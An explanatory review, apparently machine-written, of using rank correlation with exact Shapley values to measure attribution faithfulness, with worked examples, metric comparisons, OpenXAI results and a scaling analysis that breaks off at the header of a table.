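# Rank correlation with exact Shapley values as a measure of attribution faithfulness, and how it changes with the number of input features

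## Feature attributions, Shapley values and what faithful means

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to that prediction. Dozens of methods produce such numbers, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Grading a fast method therefore requires a reference, and a common choice is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Researchers compute the exact Shapley values of a prediction, run the fast method on the same prediction, and check whether the two put the features in the same order, usually with the Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, -1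 for reversed ones).

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) gives a typical example, a neural network trained to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease on a scale from 0 to 176. Its 18 input features are the patient's age and sex and 16 measurements of the voice. For one patient the network's output was 23.29, and the attribution for that output is a list of 18 signed numbers. Being male raised this patient's predicted score, while age lowered it. Researchers call such attributions local because another patient would get a different list.

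Ancona and colleagues warn against judging an attribution by whether it makes sense to an expert, such as a doctor who might find the sign of the attribution for age odd. The network may have learned a pattern no expert knows of, or may rely on a correlation with no causal meaning, and a correct attribution will then look wrong. They instead compared the attribution methods with exact Shapley values, which they computed for 100 test samples.

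In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's contribution can be calculated without game theory as its weight times its value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this calculation involves a choice, because it compares the feature's actual value with zero, which may be an arbitrary point on the scale. Non-linear models add a second difficulty, because what a feature adds to the output depends on which other features are already present.

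### Coalitions and the Shapley value

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. A coalition is any subset of the employees, and the value function $v$ gives the profit for each coalition. In a model the employees are features, a coalition $S$ is a subset of features treated as known, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those features are known. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition is the change when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The Shapley value of $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features could arrive. With $d$ features in a set $N$:

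$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Take a model with three features. Its output gets 0.6 if A or B is present (both together still give 0.6), plus 0.4 if C is present. There are six possible orders, and in each one the features collect these marginal contributions:

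| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Whichever of A and B is added first is credited with the full 0.6, so each gets 0.3 on average. The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. A adds 0.6 to the empty coalition, which has weight 1/3, and 0.6 to {C}, which has weight 1/6. It adds nothing to any coalition that contains B, so its Shapley value is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

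Shapley's reason for this particular average was a uniqueness theorem. Four axioms, which Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) define one by one in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, single it out:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to the value of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player (or dummy): a player who never adds anything gets zero.
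- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, its values are the sums of theirs.

Sarpong and Commey sketch why no other rule satisfies the axioms, and the A, B, C game illustrates the argument. It uses simple games that have value 1 when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, the null player axiom gives zero to players outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency require an equal split inside it. Every value function is a weighted sum of these simple games. The A, B, C game is 0.6 times the game for {A}, plus 0.6 times the game for {B}, minus 0.6 times the game for {A, B}, plus 0.4 times the game for {C}. By linearity, A must get 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3. The term for {A, B} is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both features are present. It is negative here because B is redundant once A is known.

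### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so defining $v(S)$ requires a rule for handling absent features, and three such rules are common.

The baseline rule replaces each absent feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero or the average. Ancona and colleagues used zero.

The marginal rule draws the absent features from the dataset without regard to the known features' values, and averages the model's output over many draws. Some of the resulting inputs never occur in reality, for instance when one person's height is combined with another person's weight.

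The conditional rule also averages, but only over values of the absent features that fit the known ones. This requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to make and check. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made Shapley values popular for explaining models, under the name SHAP. It defines these values with the conditional rule but uses the marginal rule as an approximation to compute them.

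The choice of rule matters for any comparison because, with correlated features, different rules can produce different values and rankings. Chen and colleagues point out that the axioms hold for the game, whichever rule defines it, but not automatically for the model. An "exact Shapley value" is therefore exact for a particular value function, and a test of a fast method is fair only if it uses Shapley values of the value function the method is meant to approximate.

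### Why exact values run out at about twenty features

Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions, and the formula needs the value of every one. Three features need 8 evaluations. The 18 features of the Parkinson's network need 262,144 for each sample, or about 26 million for the 100 test samples. Each additional feature doubles the number of evaluations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, and Ancona and colleagues put it at 20 to 25. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 pixels, and $2^{784}$ has 237 digits, which is too many evaluations for even a much faster computer. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (late 2026) still gives exact values only for its datasets with few features.

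Some kinds of model allow exact Shapley values to be computed efficiently. For a linear model under the baseline or marginal rule, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference average. For ensembles of decision trees, TreeSHAP works through the branches of the trees to compute exact values in polynomial time, which is how researchers obtain exact references with many more than 20 features. When the model's structure is unknown, as in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), researchers have to estimate the values unless $d$ is small.

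For images, researchers can also reduce $d$ by attributing to groups of pixels. A vision transformer is a network that takes in an image as a grid of square patches, which can serve as the groups. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Superpixels are irregular groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture, and they follow the outlines of objects better than squares do. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), superpixels reduce thousands of pixels to a few hundred units.

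A few hundred units is still far too many for exact values. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) therefore merges the 144 patches of an image into a grid of 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 cells, and switches all the patches in a cell on and off together. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses grids of the same two sizes, and 14 superpixels for another image network. The largest of these games has 16 players and 65,536 coalitions, which a computer can enumerate. However, the attributions are coarser. One cell of a 3 by 3 grid may contain both a dog's head and the fence behind it, and no attribution over cells can separate the two.

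### Estimating Shapley values

When enumeration is too expensive, the obvious move is to sample. Permutation sampling, which Rozemberczki and colleagues credit to Castro and co-workers (2009), follows the definition directly:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from the empty coalition and add the features one at a time in that order, evaluating $v$ after each.
3. Credit each feature with the change in $v$ when it arrived.
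4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

One pass takes $d + 1$ evaluations. Storing the values of the empty and full coalitions reduces this to $d - 1$ for later passes. The credits in each pass add up to the full change in output, so the estimates satisfy efficiency even after one pass. The estimates are unbiased, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

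The A, B, C game shows how this noise can change a ranking. C gets 0.4 in every order, so a single pass estimates its value exactly. But that pass gives 0.6 to either A or B and nothing to the other, so the top feature is always wrong. After ten passes, C correctly ranks first in about two out of three runs, and after a hundred it almost always does.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets at the same numbers by regression. The idea is to approximate the game with a sum in which each feature has one fixed coefficient, and to choose the weights of the regression so that the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values. The weight of a coalition $S$ is

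$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and this favours coalitions that are very small or very large. The procedure has four steps:

1. Evaluate $v$ for the empty and the full coalition. Their difference is what the coefficients must add up to.
2. Draw coalitions at random, with probability proportional to $w(S)$, and evaluate $v$ for each.
3. Find the coefficients that minimise the squared gap between $v(S)$ and the sum $v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$ over the sampled coalitions, subject to the constraint from step 1.
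4. Take the coefficients as the attribution.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes all coalitions. With three features, the six coalitions of one or two members all have the same weight, and the coefficients must add up to 1.0. The coalition {A} has value 0.6, which implies a coefficient of 0.6 for A. The coalition {B, C} has value 1.0, which implies a coefficient of 0 for A. The least-squares coefficient is the midpoint, 0.3, and B gets 0.3 in the same way. For C, the coalitions {C} and {A, B} both imply 0.4, so its coefficient is 0.4. The fit misses by 0.3 for every coalition that contains just one of A and B, because no sum of fixed coefficients can represent two features that substitute for each other.

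The regression is attractive because each evaluation helps estimate all the coefficients at once, while in plain sampling, as Fumagalli and colleagues note, each evaluation informs at most two Shapley values. Covert and Lee (2021) studied the regression estimates in *Improving KernelSHAP*. The estimates converge to the exact values as the number of samples grows, and in 250 repeated runs on one prediction from census data, nearly all of the error was variance rather than bias. Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, which evaluates every sampled coalition together with its complement. In the example above, {A} and {B, C} are always evaluated as a pair, so the regression includes both of A's targets or neither.

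Both estimators start from scratch for every new prediction. A trained explainer is a neural network that does most of the computation during training and then produces the whole attribution for an input in one forward pass. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains one without using Shapley values as targets. Each training step draws an input and a coalition, evaluates $v$, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the same squared gap that KernelSHAP minimises, averaged over the dataset. A perfect explainer under this loss would output exact Shapley values, but in practice the outputs are approximate, and training takes time and evaluations of $v$.

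Gradient methods use no coalitions. Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output in that feature. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the feature's change from the baseline. Ancona and colleagues show that both methods return exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. Both can differ from Shapley values when the model is non-linear, even for a function as simple as $x_1 x_2^2$ at the point (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The output is zero unless both features are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3, and Gradient × Input gives 1 and 2. Both methods rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, although the two features have equal Shapley values.

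### Fidelity and faithfulness

Comparing any of these methods with exact Shapley values measures approximation fidelity, or how close the estimates come to the Shapley values of the same value function. Faithfulness is a broader concept that describes how well an attribution reflects what the model does. Rank correlation with exact Shapley values measures faithfulness only if Shapley values are the right target.

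*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) documents that researchers use both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for the same property, which has several competing formal definitions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate faithfulness from the other things people want of an explanation, and to treat it as a matter of degree because perhaps no method can meet a strict yes-or-no standard. Faithfulness is most often confused with plausibility, but a fluent explanation can persuade readers and still fail to reflect the computations behind the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that every measurement of faithfulness relies on some proxy because the decision process can't be observed directly.

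Recent evaluations tend to report agreement with Shapley values separately from how well the attributions describe the model's behaviour, whatever names they use for the two. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) measure the error of a trained explainer against a long run of KernelSHAP. For a separate faithfulness score, they remove features in order of importance and measure how quickly the model loses confidence. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) reports the correlation with reference Shapley values, along with a score that needs no reference and measures how well the summed attributions of the features in a random coalition predict that coalition's value.

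Attributions can score perfectly on one kind of measure and badly on the other. The exact Shapley values of the A, B, C game have perfect fidelity, but their result on the second score from *OperatorSHAP*, using the usual definition of $R^2$, is -0.2, which is worse than guessing the average value for every coalition. Another model, which adds 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C, has the same Shapley values, but for this model they score a perfect 1. A user who sees only the attributions cannot tell the two models apart, even though removing A lowers the second model's output to 0.7 and leaves the first model's output at 1.0.

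A gap appears in real models as well as in this toy example. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the importance that SHAP assigns to 116 features with the effect of intervening on each one. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into more readable components. The correlation was 0.256 in the part of the experiment with a linear model and 0.279 in the part with a small neural network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have the same score in the linear part, and Shapley values for linear models follow from a simple formula, so poor estimation is unlikely to explain such a low correlation.

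## How agreement is scored: rank correlation and its alternatives

The exact Shapley values of a prediction and a fast method's estimates are two lists of $d$ numbers, and a test has to reduce them to a score. The definition of Shapley values doesn't specify which score to use. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, notes in its catalogue of explanation metrics that any suitable similarity measure can be used. In their test on the Parkinson's network, Ancona and colleagues reported the root mean squared error to measure the size of the errors and the Spearman correlation to measure agreement on the ranking. The choice matters because a method can do well on one score and badly on another.

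### The scores and what each leaves out

Let $\phi_i$ be the exact Shapley value of feature $i$ and $\hat\phi_i$ its estimate. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2$$

An error of 0.05 in one feature's attribution adds the same amount to the mean squared error (MSE) whether that attribution is the largest or the smallest, and whether or not the error changes the ranking. The MSE also depends on the units of the output, so it can't be compared between a model that predicts house prices and one that predicts probabilities. Variants include its square root (RMSE), the L2 error (the square root of the summed squares) and the L1 error (the sum of the absolute differences).

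The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs $(\phi_i, \hat\phi_i)$ lie to a rising straight line. With bars for averages over the features:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)(\hat\phi_i-\bar{\hat\phi})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2\,\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\bar{\hat\phi})^2}}$$

Doubling every estimate, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves $r$ unchanged. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages:

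$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i\phi_i\hat\phi_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2\,\sum_i\hat\phi_i^2}}$$

It too is unaffected by doubling, but it does change when every estimate shifts by a constant.

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If feature $i$ has rank $r_i$ in the exact values and $s_i$ in the estimates, and there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i(r_i-s_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

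The Kendall correlation compares features two at a time. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same feature first, and discordant if they do not. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c-n_d}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Kendall and Spearman correlations both ignore the size of the attributions, so a gap of 0.001 between two features' attributions counts as much as a gap of 10 if the ranking is the same. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) writes both in one general form, which makes the difference between them explicit. Kendall uses only which feature in each pair ranks higher, while Spearman also uses how many places apart they are. Two random rankings score zero on average under either measure.

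Precision at $k$ compares only the top of the list. If $T_k$ is the true top $k$ and $\hat T_k$ the estimated one,

$$P@k = \frac{|T_k\cap\hat T_k|}{k}$$

The order within the top $k$ makes no difference, and neither does anything below it.

### One example, two winners

Suppose the exact values of five features are (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04). Estimate A is (0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10) and estimate B is (0.50, 0.30, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10).

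| Score | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1 | 0.6 |
| Kendall | 1 | 0.4 |
| Precision at 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision at 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pearson | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Cosine | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| MSE | 0.0128 | 0.0014 |

A ranks every feature correctly but shrinks the differences between them, giving the largest attribution as 0.30 instead of 0.50 and the smallest as two and a half times its true value. B is exact for three features but swaps the values of the third and fifth. Each of those two moves two places, so the squared rank differences add up to 8 and Spearman's correlation is $1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. The swap also reverses three of the ten pairs, so Kendall's correlation is $(7-3)/10 = 0.4$. However, each swapped value is off by only 0.06, and B's MSE is about a ninth of A's.

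Which estimate is better depends on its use. Someone choosing three features to keep would pick the right ones with A but not with B. B is better for finding how much of the output one feature accounts for, because it correctly puts the share at half, while A puts it at 30%.

### The case for ranks

The main argument for ranks is that people read attributions as an ordered list. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen cared about the order of the top features, and 16 also checked the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary counted for more than credit score in a loan decision. These answers support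 precision at $k$ at least as well as they support Spearman, since nobody described reading the whole list.

The other argument for ranks is that attribution methods use different scales. In the same interviews, 24 of the 25 interviewees said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to a model's behaviour around one input and returns its coefficients, while SHAP returns shares of the output. Ranks can be compared across the two methods, and they also allow averages over models with different units. Lombardo adds that when a few values are much larger than the rest, a Pearson correlation computed from a sample varies more than a Spearman correlation does.

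The scale argument is weaker for methods that estimate Shapley values directly. KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and a trained explainer all estimate the same quantities in the same units, and if one of them returned values at half their true size, a rank correlation would not detect the error. Some applications need accurate magnitudes. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026), in which the players are sellers of datasets instead of features, reports the MSE alongside the Spearman and Kendall correlations to check that the estimated values themselves are right.

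### Small features, ties, signs and averages

Rank correlation weights every position in the list equally. In the five-feature example, swapping the estimates of the two largest features gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9, and so does swapping the two smallest. But the first swap has an MSE of 0.016, 100 times the second's 0.00016.

This matters because the order of small features is often mostly noise. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces influence between the internal features of an image generator, though it does not use Shapley values. In the part of the network that handles text, the median Pearson correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.76, but the median Spearman correlation was only 0.56. Predictions matched measurements well for the strong influences. Among the weak and middling ones, features with nearly the same predicted influence had very different measured effects, so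 noise determined their order. Fumagalli and colleagues suspect that small Shapley values caused a similar problem in games with 60 or more players, where their method did well on precision at 5 but worse than its competitors on Spearman correlation.

Very small values also take a lot of computation to estimate. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) compares sampled with exact Shapley values for the members of voting ensembles, groups of models that vote on each prediction. Sampling recovered most of the rankings well, but in some configurations the rank correlations were below 0.3. Some relative errors were also large, probably because the values were so small that only a very large sample could estimate them accurately.

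One remedy is a weighted Spearman correlation, which gives each feature a weight that falls with its rank, for instance 1/rank averaged over the two lists. The exchange at the top then scores 0.80 and the exchange at the bottom 0.95. But Lombardo points out that weighting breaks the symmetry that made the scores of random rankings average zero, so a weighted score of zero no longer means "no agreement", and proposes a transformation that restores the zero point. Without this correction, weighted scores from lists of different lengths are hard to compare.

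Another option is the inclusion-exclusion error, which Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) use in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* to measure how large the mistakes in the top $k$ are. It is the smallest tolerance $\varepsilon$ for which every chosen feature has a true value no more than $\varepsilon$ below the $k$-th largest, and every omitted feature has a true value no more than $\varepsilon$ above it. Estimate B's top three wrongly includes the fifth feature, whose true value is 0.04, in place of one whose true value is 0.10, so its error is 0.06. If those two values had been 0.099 and 0.100, the precision at 3 would still be 0.67, but the inclusion-exclusion error would be 0.001.

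Ties cause a different problem. The A, B, C game has exact values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so A and B tie for second place, and the usual convention gives each a rank of 2.5. An estimate of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.40 is off by at most 0.01, but it breaks the tie, which lowers its Spearman correlation to 0.87. Real models can have many ties at zero, since a tree ensemble may never use some of its features. If 90 of 100 features have no effect, and an estimator ranks the other ten perfectly but gives each of the 90 a different tiny positive value, its Spearman correlation is 0.52, however small those values are. If every exact value is the same, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

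Precision at $k$ needs a rule for ties at the cut-off. Kolpaczki and colleagues accept any set of $k$ features whose Shapley values have the largest possible sum, so in the A, B, C game both {C, A} and {C, B} count as a correct top two.

Because Shapley values can be negative, researchers have to decide whether to rank the signed values or their absolute sizes. If the exact values are (0.5, -0.4, 0.1), the signed top two are the first and third features, while the absolute top two are the first and second. Kolpaczki and colleagues use signed values and leave the absolute version for later work, while Krishna and colleagues define the top features by absolute size. Absolute ranking is closer to what "important" usually means, but it would give a perfect score to an estimate with every sign reversed. Of the 25 data scientists, 19 considered the direction of a contribution critical. One gave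 the example of two explanations that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against a loan denial. A signed ranking puts features with almost no effect in the middle and the strongest negative ones at the bottom, so even a signed version of precision at $k$ omits features that may matter a great deal.

An average over inputs can also hide how much the scores vary. A mean Spearman correlation of 0.8 may come from a method that scores about 0.8 on every input, or from one that scores 1 on four inputs out of five and 0 on the fifth. Single scores are also unreliable when there are few features. The Spearman correlation between two random rankings of $d$ features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$, which is 0.5 for five features and 0.1 for 101. A score of 0.5 on one prediction could therefore easily be due to chance with five features, but this is very unlikely with a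 hundred.

### Whether the scores agree in practice

Evidence from several settings suggests that the best method often depends on whether methods are scored by rank or by error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, studied data from several sites, such as hospitals, where some sites never recorded certain features. They scored estimates of global importance (Shapley values for a model's performance over a whole population) against reference values computed from all 1,024 coalitions of ten features. Their MSE is summed over the features.

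On a linear model, the paper's own method had an MSE of 0.052 and an estimator using a single site had 0.175, but both had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Filling in missing features with their averages reached 0.99, even with an MSE of 0.118, more than twice that of the paper's method. The importances in this model are well spaced, so fairly large errors leave the order intact. On a more irregular model, the single-site estimator and filling in averages had almost equal MSEs, 0.061 and 0.062, but their Spearman correlations were 0.95 and 0.86. Two pairs of features in that model are equally important by construction, so small errors can reorder them.

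Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, found a starker mismatch between MSE and rank correlation. They ran KernelSHAP with five random seeds on the same texts and compared the runs with each other, which measures stability instead of agreement with exact values. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the MSE between runs was 0.01 with both 25 and 8,000 samples. The Spearman correlation, however, rose from 0.06 with 25 samples to 0.76 with 8,000, and the average overlap in the top five rose from about one word to about four. This is probably because many of the scores are close to zero, so the squared differences between them are small even when their order changes. A low MSE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the Shapley values are.

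Kolpaczki and colleagues provide a mechanism for such disagreements. Ranking two features requires only the difference between their estimates, and errors that raise or lower both by the same amount cancel out. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the sampled contributions of feature $i$, the variance of the difference between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sigma_{i,j}^2 = \sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)$$

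where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are contributions sampled in the same round. For unbiased methods that sample every feature equally often, the expected MSE depends only on the individual variances. The covariance affects the ranking and leaves the MSE alone.

Their sampling method uses this by drawing one random coalition per round and measuring every feature's contribution to it, so that all features share much of the same random error. They compared it with permutation sampling on games of 10 to 20 players, with exhaustively computed Shapley values as the reference and 1,000 runs per result. The two methods had nearly the same MSE for the same number of evaluations, as the theory predicts, but the new method was clearly better at finding the top $k$.

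The most direct comparison of scores comes from a simulation of class imbalance, where one outcome is rare in the training data. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara (2026) ranked six treatments for imbalance with eleven scores and computed the Kendall correlation between the resulting rankings. The rankings from the rank-based and top-$k$ scores all correlated with one another at 0.47 or more, and those from Spearman and Kendall at 0.87. The L1 and L2 errors produced identical rankings, but these correlated with the Spearman ranking at only 0.07. Six treatments form 15 pairs, so 0.07 means that the two rankings put 8 pairs in the same order and 7 in the opposite order, about what would be expected by chance.

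In Kara's simulation, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.73 with Spearman and -0.20 with the L1 and L2 errors, although it is computed from the attribution values rather than their ranks. Like Spearman, cosine similarity doesn't depend on overall scale. The measures may therefore have disagreed less because some use ranks and others use values than because some treatments made all attributions larger or smaller. With only six treatments, a change in one can shift these correlations a good deal, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

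Some researchers now report different aspects of agreement separately. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, use three scores: one for finding the right variables, the Spearman correlation for the order of their importance, and a normalised RMSE for its relative size. Separating the scores affected their conclusions. When importance meant what a variable adds to all the others, tabular foundation models (pretrained networks for data in tables) recovered order and size better on average than older methods, but more often only matched them at identifying which variables mattered.

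### OpenXAI: ranking against known coefficients

A high rank correlation is informative only if the reference suits the question at hand, and some well-known benchmarks use a reference other than Shapley values. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) tested attribution methods on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They treated the known weights, or coefficients, as the correct explanation of every prediction. For each of the first 1,000 test inputs, they computed the Spearman correlation between the attribution and the coefficients over all features, then averaged these correlations.

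The coefficients come from the model rather than from the process that generated the data, because the two can depend on different features. If the true outcome depends on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, an accurate model may use C and D instead. An explanation that names C and D would then be right about the model but would be scored as wrong if it were compared with the data-generating process.

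OpenXAI also includes five scores that Krishna and colleagues had proposed. Feature agreement is the same as precision at $k$. Rank agreement counts only the top features that have the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts those with the same position and sign. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs in the same order, so without ties the Kendall correlation is twice this share minus one. The results below are for HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, and Adult Income, which has 13.

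| Method | HELOC: Spearman | HELOC: rank agreement | Adult Income: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.682 | 0.876 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.029 | 0.319 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.291 | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Random numbers | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.003 |

LIME's two results on HELOC show how strict it is to require exact positions. In a list of 23 features, swapping the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on leaves the Spearman correlation at 0.99 but only one feature in its original place.

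SHAP scores poorly, with rank agreement below that of random numbers, but a coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. The coefficient is the effect of raising a feature by one unit, and it is the same for every input. The Shapley value also depends on how far the feature's value in this input is from its average. For a model that outputs $3x_1 + x_2$, with both averages at zero, and the input (0.1, 2), the coefficients are 3 and 1, while the Shapley values are 0.3 and 2. The coefficients rank $x_1$ first, but the Shapley values rank $x_2$ first because $x_1$ is barely above its average and adds little to this prediction.

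Exact Shapley values would therefore also score low on OpenXAI. Sampling error may account for part of SHAP's result, but Gradient × Input uses no sampling and has the same score on HELOC, 0.291. Gradient × Input gives the exact Shapley values for linear models with a zero baseline, and logistic regression is linear until it converts the weighted sum into a probability. If the reference were the Shapley values of that sum, Gradient × Input would score 1 and the plain gradient would drop to 0.29. Integrated Gradients also scored 1.000 on OpenXAI, which is possible only if the implementation leaves out the final multiplication by each feature's change from the baseline. With that step and a zero baseline, it would rank the features exactly as Gradient × Input does.

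OpenXAI's scores that do not require a known answer do not settle the matter. One of them adds a little random noise to the features an attribution ranks highest and measures how much the predicted probability changes. On HELOC, the change was 0.076 for the gradient and 0.045 for SHAP. But adding a little noise to a feature again tests the model's sensitivity to it, which is what coefficients measure, so this score favours the gradient for the same reason.

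The earlier benchmark XAI-Bench does use Shapley values as a reference. According to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), its "Shapley Correlation" is the Pearson correlation between an attribution and exact Shapley values, on datasets small enough to compute them. The two benchmarks thus differ in both the reference and the type of correlation, so a method's result on one is weak evidence of its result on the other.

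## What theory and simulations predict as the number of features grows

Once the reference and score are fixed, how well sampled Shapley values agree with exact ones depends on the size of the sampling errors relative to the differences between the features' exact values. Adding features makes the errors larger, because the same number of model evaluations has to cover more features, and it can also shrink the differences. A short calculation for permutation sampling illustrates the scale of the effect, but its figures depend on simplifying assumptions and are not measurements.

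### Expected rank agreement for permutation sampling

One random order costs about $d$ evaluations, so a budget of $m$ evaluations buys $m/d$ orders. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a feature's marginal contributions from one order to the next, and assume that it is the same for all features. The estimate is an average of $m/d$ contributions, so the variance of its error is

$$\frac{s^2}{m/d} = \frac{s^2 d}{m}$$

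Let $t$ be the standard deviation of the exact Shapley values across the $d$ features. If the errors are unrelated to the exact values, the estimates have variance $t^2 + s^2d/m$ and their covariance with the exact values is $t^2$. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is then

$$r = \frac{t^2}{t\,\sqrt{t^2 + s^2d/m}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(s/t)^2\,d/m}}$$

If the exact values and the errors are both normally distributed, a standard formula converts this to a Spearman correlation:

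$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$$

The ratio $s/t$ reflects how strongly the features interact. In an additive model, a feature contributes the same amount in every order, so $s$ is zero and one order gives the exact Shapley values for any number of features. In the A, B, C game, where A and B substitute for each other, the average of $s^2$ is 0.06 and $t^2$ is 0.0022, so $(s/t)^2$ is 27.

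When $s = t$, a budget of 1,000 evaluations covers 100 orders of 10 features, and the expected Spearman correlation is about 0.99. With 100 features, the same budget covers ten orders and the correlation is about 0.95. With 784 features, the number of pixels in a small image of a digit, it covers 1.3 orders and the correlation is about 0.73. Only $d/m$ changes between these cases, so increasing the budget in proportion to the number of features prevents the decline. Keeping the correlation at about 0.99 takes 100 evaluations per feature, or 10,000 for 100 features and 78,400 for 784.

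This assumes that the spread of the Shapley values stays the same as features are added, which may not be true. If the output is a probability, the Shapley values add up to at most 1, so their average is at most $1/d$. When many features matter to a similar degree, the spread shrinks along with the average. If $t$ falls as $1/d$ while $s$ keeps its 10-feature value, then at 100 features $s$ is ten times $t$, and the expected Spearman correlation drops to about 0.29.

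That second case is pessimistic, because $s$ often has to shrink too. Suppose adding a feature never lowers the output and the total rise is 1. In any order, the $d$ contributions are then non-negative and sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most 1 and $s^2$ averages at most $1/d$. For $s$ to stay constant while the Shapley values shrink, features must push the output up and down by large amounts that cancel. The table therefore includes a middle case, in which $s$ falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$. All three cases start from $s = t$ at 10 features.

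| | $s = t$ throughout | $t$ falls as $1/d$, $s$ as $1/\sqrt{d}$ | $t$ falls as $1/d$, $s$ constant |
|---|---|---|---|
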